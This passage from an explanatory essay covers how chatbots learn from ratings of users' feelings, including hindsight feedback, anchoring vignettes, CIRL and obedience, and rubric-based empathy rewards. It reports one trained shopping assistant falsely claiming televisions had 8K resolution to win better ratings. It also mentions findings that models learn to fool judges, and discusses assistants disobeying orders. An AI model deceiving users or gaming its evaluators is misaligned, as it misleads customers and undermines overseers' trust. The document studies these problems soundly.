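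The method is much weaker for a single event. If the phone buzzes six times in a 16-hour day, the chance that any buzz falls during the call is only about 15%. People may also ignore the phone when they are most upset, so the record can miss the worst moments.

Day reconstruction, which Kahneman and others introduced in 2004, covers a whole day with one questionnaire. Ruth divides the previous day into episodes, writes down what she was doing in each and who was there, and then rates how she felt. The concrete details are meant to help her recall the feeling instead of relying on a general impression. The method's developers found that it reproduced some patterns from momentary sampling, such as how tiredness rises and falls over a day.

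If Ruth lists the call as twenty minutes at 3 out of 10 and five minutes at 9, the average weighted by time is

$$\frac{20 \times 3 + 5 \times 9}{25} = 4.2$$

If she lists it as one episode, she may give the 7 she remembers, so the result depends on how finely she divides the day.

Neither method makes her more frank. If she adds three points to her ratings out of politeness, she can do so during the call as easily as a week later.

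### Two people's "6"

Even frank people use rating scales differently. In 2004, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues proposed correcting for this with anchoring vignettes. People rate both themselves and one or more fictional characters, whose situations are the same for everyone.

Suppose Ruth and Martin both rate their week 6 out of 10. They then read about Ana, who likes her job but is lonely most evenings, and Bea, who likes her job and sees friends often.

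| | Rating of Ana | Rating of Bea | Rating of own week | Own week compared with the characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth | 4 | 8 | 6 | Better than Ana's, worse than Bea's |
| Martin | 7 | 9 | 6 | Worse than both |

Martin gives high numbers to everybody, so his 6 describes a worse week than Ruth's 6. In the surveys that King and colleagues analysed, people in China said they had more say in their government than people in Mexico did, although Mexico had competitive elections. Comparing each person's answer with that person's ratings of the fictional characters reversed the order.

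The correction requires people to rate themselves and the characters by the same standard. If Ruth is polite about her own feelings but blunt about Ana's, the vignettes won't reveal what she is hiding. People must also imagine the characters in the same way, but someone who loves quiet evenings may think Ana is having a fine time. The method also only ranks people. It places Martin below Ruth without showing how far below, so it answers only part of Bond and Lang's objection.

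### Rating advice after the outcome

Someone who rates advice as soon as they receive it has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can influence that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose collecting the rating after the person has seen the consequences. Real consequences can be harmful or slow to appear, so the researchers use a language model to simulate them.

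Let $\theta$ be what the user wants, $z$ her state of mind after the conversation and $s$ the state of the world. $EU$ is how well things will go for her on average. The two kinds of feedback then estimate

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s, z; \theta)\big] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[EU(s, z; \theta)\big]$$

Here $b$ is what she believes about the world, which the chatbot can distort by telling her that a television has a feature it lacks. $P$ is the simulator's estimate of the world. If developers keep the chatbot's replies out of the simulator's input, the estimate may still be wrong, but the chatbot can't raise its reward by distorting it.

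The researchers trained small models as shopping assistants that knew the details of three products, while a larger model played the customer and judged the service. When the judge rated each conversation immediately, ratings rose during training but customers' outcomes got worse. One assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. With simulated hindsight, both ratings and outcomes improved.

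Liang and colleagues then had 200 people try assistants trained in these two ways. Participants chose a product or bought nothing, then rated the service from 1 to 5. They rated it again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement they had been given. Buying nothing scored 0, an unsuitable product scored -1, and a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one.

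| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Outcome score | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings couldn't tell the two assistants apart, yet people who used the first would have done better on average by buying nothing.

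Whether a television has 8K resolution is a simple fact, but to give hindsight on reply B, a simulator would have to predict whether Ruth's friend picks up the phone and what she says. Developers could instead ask Ruth a week later, which would be slower but would involve the real friend. Ruth would be answering from memory, though, and memory can be wrong. The formulas also hold $\theta$ fixed, so hindsight corrects false expectations but not changes the chatbot has made to what a person wants.

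### Faces and bodies

Sensors can give some evidence of feelings that people can't describe or don't want to. A heart-rate monitor, for example, works even when Ruth is too polite to say how she feels. But her heart beats faster when she is frightened, excited or climbing stairs, so her heart rate is a better guide to how stirred up she is than to whether the feeling is pleasant.

A 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found only a loose link between facial expressions and emotions, even though people seem to read faces easily. People scowl when they are angry more often than chance would predict, but they often show anger in other ways and scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating. Expressions also vary with the situation and the culture.

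A calculation with invented numbers shows what a loose link does to an inference. Suppose Ruth is angry 10% of the time, scowls during 40% of her angry moments, and scowls during 10% of the rest. When a camera catches her scowling, the probability that she is angry is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.1} \approx 0.31$$

The scowl triples the probability that Ruth is angry, but a program that concluded she was angry would still be wrong more than two-thirds of the time. It would do better to treat the scowl as a reason to ask her how she feels, especially if she has just typed that everything is fine.

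Keerthana and Gupta (2025), in *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning*, would put such signals into training. In their design, a system estimates a user's emotional state from text, voice or her own reports. It earns reward for engaging her and for responding in a way that suits that state. It also has to keep emotional and ethical harm, $C$, below a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C_t\Big] \le d$$

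A limit on harm has an advantage over a penalty, because a chatbot can offset the points it loses for upsetting someone by engaging her more, but no amount of engagement allows it to exceed the limit. But the limit applies to average harm, so a limit of 0.05 would allow a chatbot to do 1 unit of harm to 2% of users and none to the others, for an average of 0.02. The proposal is also purely conceptual, and every error in the emotion estimate carries over into its measure of harm. If the system misses Ruth's shame, it can make her feel worse without registering any harm.

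### Being unsure and deferring

A system that learns from imperfect evidence should at least allow for the possibility that it is wrong. Standard RLHF fits one reward model and optimises a policy against it. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the machine instead tracks its uncertainty about the reward and takes that uncertainty into account when it acts.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models value learning as a game between a human and a robot. Both are rewarded according to what the human values, but only the human knows what that is. The robot starts with a range of guesses and updates them as it watches her. It aims to satisfy her desires rather than adopt them, so if it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it tries to get coffee for her, not for itself.

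Because both players want the same thing, the human has a reason to teach. In one of their examples, she values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1 - \theta$. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta$ is 0.52 and she considers only the first round, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that had thought every value of $\theta$ equally likely would then guess that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04 in the first round, but a robot that understands the hint makes 50 of each, worth 50.

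Ruth could do something similar with a chatbot. She slightly prefers sympathy to candour, but she might ask for equal amounts of both because she knows that if she asked for more sympathy, the chatbot would give her only sympathy. An ordinary learner would take her request literally.

Uncertainty about what a person wants also gives the robot a reason to defer to her, since her orders are evidence about it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that if the robot's model of her is right, acting on its average estimate of her preferences never does worse, on average, than following every order. It does better if some of her orders don't serve her own preferences, so in theory a good assistant would occasionally disobey.

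#### When the model of the person is wrong

Milli and colleagues found that this advantage can vanish if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a chatbot assumes that Ruth cares only about comfort and brevity, and that more of either is never bad. Reply A is both more comforting and shorter than reply B, but Ruth asks for B because she wants candour. No preference the chatbot can attribute to her would make B the better choice, so it treats her request as a mistake and sends A.

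"Should Robots be Obedient?" finds that a robot is more obedient when its model of a person's preferences includes irrelevant features, so it recommends erring towards complexity. It also treats disagreement with a person's first order as a warning sign. With no earlier evidence, the most likely explanation of that order is that she wants what she asked for, so a robot that disagrees is probably missing something and should start obeying.

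That check wouldn't catch a wrong reporting function. Suppose Ruth adds 3 to every rating, and the learner assumes that her errors are random, with a standard deviation of 2. Its margin of error after $n$ ratings is $2/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1 after four ratings and 0.2 after a hundred. If she actually feels like a 4, the learner is by then nearly certain that she feels like a 7. It also has almost no reason to ask her again, because it asks only when it is unsure.

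*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made CIRL much faster to compute and dropped the requirement that the human be rational. The robot can then plan for a person who makes mistakes, but developers still have to tell it what kind of mistakes she makes, which requires a normative assumption. A safer learner would keep considering several reporting functions, including one where Ruth is polite, and never rule them out based on ratings alone.

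### Rewarding good support at each turn

Other researchers have changed what the chatbot aims for. RLVER, Tencent's method, rewards a rise in the user's mood. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, reward the quality of the support instead, and let the standard change as the conversation develops. Their method, Context-Adaptive Rubric Evolution (CARE), has one model write a marking scheme before each reply. The scheme covers understanding the user's situation, validating her feelings and helping her move forward. It gives each a weight $w_d$, and another model scores the reply on each. If $\bar{s}_d$ is the average score on dimension $d$, the reward is

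$$r = \sum_d w_d\, \bar{s}_d, \qquad \sum_d w_d = 1$$

CARE tends to put most weight on validation early in a conversation and more on understanding after about eight turns. In the table, the marks for Ruth's two replies and the early weights are invented. The later weights are the ones CARE gave to a conversation about a possible break-up.

| | Understanding | Validation | Moving forward | Reward, early weights (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | Reward, later weights (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) |
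| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reply A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Reply B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

Later in the conversation, B wins easily. On Ruth's first message, A still wins narrowly, because validation counts for so much.

Chatbots trained with CARE scored far higher than earlier ones on three tests of empathy, but the size of the gain depends on which language model does the scoring. On one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave RLVER about 15 and the CARE version 84, while GPT-5.5 gave them 19 and 38. Fifteen human annotators with backgrounds related to psychology also preferred CARE, choosing its reply over two rivals 51.5% of the time, when chance would give 33%. The marking schemes are less reliable. On 166 pairs of replies, they gave the higher score to the one people preferred in 59.4% of cases and to the other in 29.1%, with ties in the rest.

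The annotators were judging support meant for someone else, so these results don't show that users felt better or made wiser decisions. Huang and colleagues warn that their method could make a chatbot more persuasive as well as more supportive. Someone should also run the Tsinghua test on the chatbot to check whether it tells people at fault that they did nothing wrong.

#### Penalising a chatbot for copying a mood

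Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026), in *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*, worry that chatbots reinforce teenagers' anxieties by echoing them. They propose subtracting points when the emotional tone of a reply $y$ is too close to that of the message $x$:

$$R = R_{\text{helpful}} - \lambda \max\big(0,\; \mathrm{sim}(E(x), E(y)) - \tau\big)$$

$E$ is a program that represents the sentiment of a text. The suggested values are $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.3$. Similarity can't exceed 1, so the largest penalty is $0.1 \times (1 - 0.3) = 0.07$. If the reward model scored reply A one point above reply B, the penalty would hardly matter.

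Raising $\lambda$ would expose a bigger problem, which is that matching someone's tone isn't the same as agreeing with them. A cheerful reply telling Ruth that she is wonderful and did nothing wrong escapes the penalty because its tone is very different from that of her angry message, while a sad, gentle reply that also mentions her friend's side might be penalized. The proposal is untested. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot trained this way could respond coldly to someone in acute distress, and they want a separate safety system to take over in a crisis. They also accept that valuing challenge over validation may impose Western habits on people who don't share them.

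### Training for well-being or for a role

In August 2026, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues argued in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that AI companies should offer at least one mode trained for users' long-term well-being. Users would opt in and choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them.

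Anderson and colleagues describe someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest has lost interest. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but after weeks of hearing it she may have put off facing the truth, and rating each reply separately would miss this. They suggest three methods that could detect it. The easiest is to score each reply for habits that psychologists link to well-being, such as considering another person's perspective. A harder one is to train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The one that takes the most work is to follow up with people and favour the conversations that left them with less regret.

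Predictions made partway through a conversation can also serve as hints during training. If developers add them as a potential, like the one that hid Ruth's dread on the walk to her friend's house, the hints cancel out over the whole conversation, so they don't change which policy is best. They speed up learning but can't repair a badly chosen goal. Anderson and colleagues have not trained such a mode, so we have no evidence yet that it would work.

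Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace the target more thoroughly, by aligning an assistant with the norms that people would endorse for its role. They would use preferences only as evidence about those norms and about the person the assistant is helping. They point out that RLHF already works a little like this, because hired evaluators usually judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless, not whether they would enjoy it.

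On this account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps them understand the options without pretending one is best. It puts the person's values ahead of a passing request, lets those values change without manipulating them, and respects other people. If someone wants to hurt another person out of anger, the assistant might try to talk them out of it.

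Under these norms, reply B is better even if every user clicks on A. Developers could also use them to criticise the assistant that Ruth rates so highly in spring, because a good assistant wouldn't have turned her against her friends. But somebody still has to judge whether a given reply meets the norm, and Wen and colleagues found that training on such judgements can make a model better at fooling the judge. The norms also give an assistant little information about how Ruth feels, so even if it knows it should be kind, it still has to work out what would be kind to her.

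### The charge of paternalism

Ruth asked for comfort, so it can seem presumptuous for developers to decide that she ought to hear her friend's side. This objection has force because a chatbot's knowledge of her feelings is so uncertain. Milli and colleagues' results also support caution, since disobeying someone for her own good reliably helps her only if the system's model of her is right.

However, training on clicks also steers Ruth without anyone asking her, towards whatever users tend to reward when they are upset. Developers therefore can't avoid steering users, though this doesn't show that the developers' own idea of well-being is any better than what clicks reward.

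What the chatbot does with its opinion also matters. Reply B leaves Ruth free to stay angry and never ring her friend. If the chatbot refused to help her write an angry message, or hid the option of ending the friendship, it would take the decision away from her. Mentioning the friend's side gives her more to consider, though a chatbot that did so every night after she had asked it to stop would be overbearing.

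A measure of well-being can impose values less visibly. Anderson and colleagues suggest using established questionnaires such as the PERMA Profiler, which counts good relationships as part of flourishing. A contented hermit would score badly on that part, and a chatbot trained to raise his score would keep nudging him towards company. It would be fairer to measure his progress towards goals he has chosen himself.

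Anderson and colleagues propose that users choose the mode, see brief reasons when the chatbot disagrees, and be able to overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people. Users' preferences can also change. Ruth might choose the coach on a calm Sunday and switch to the concierge at midnight after the quarrel. Blocking the switch would put what she wanted on Sunday ahead of what she wants now. The chatbot could remind her of her earlier choice and then do as she asks, which might annoy her but would leave her in control. A reminder would not help people who never choose the coach, who may include those who rely most on hearing that they are right.
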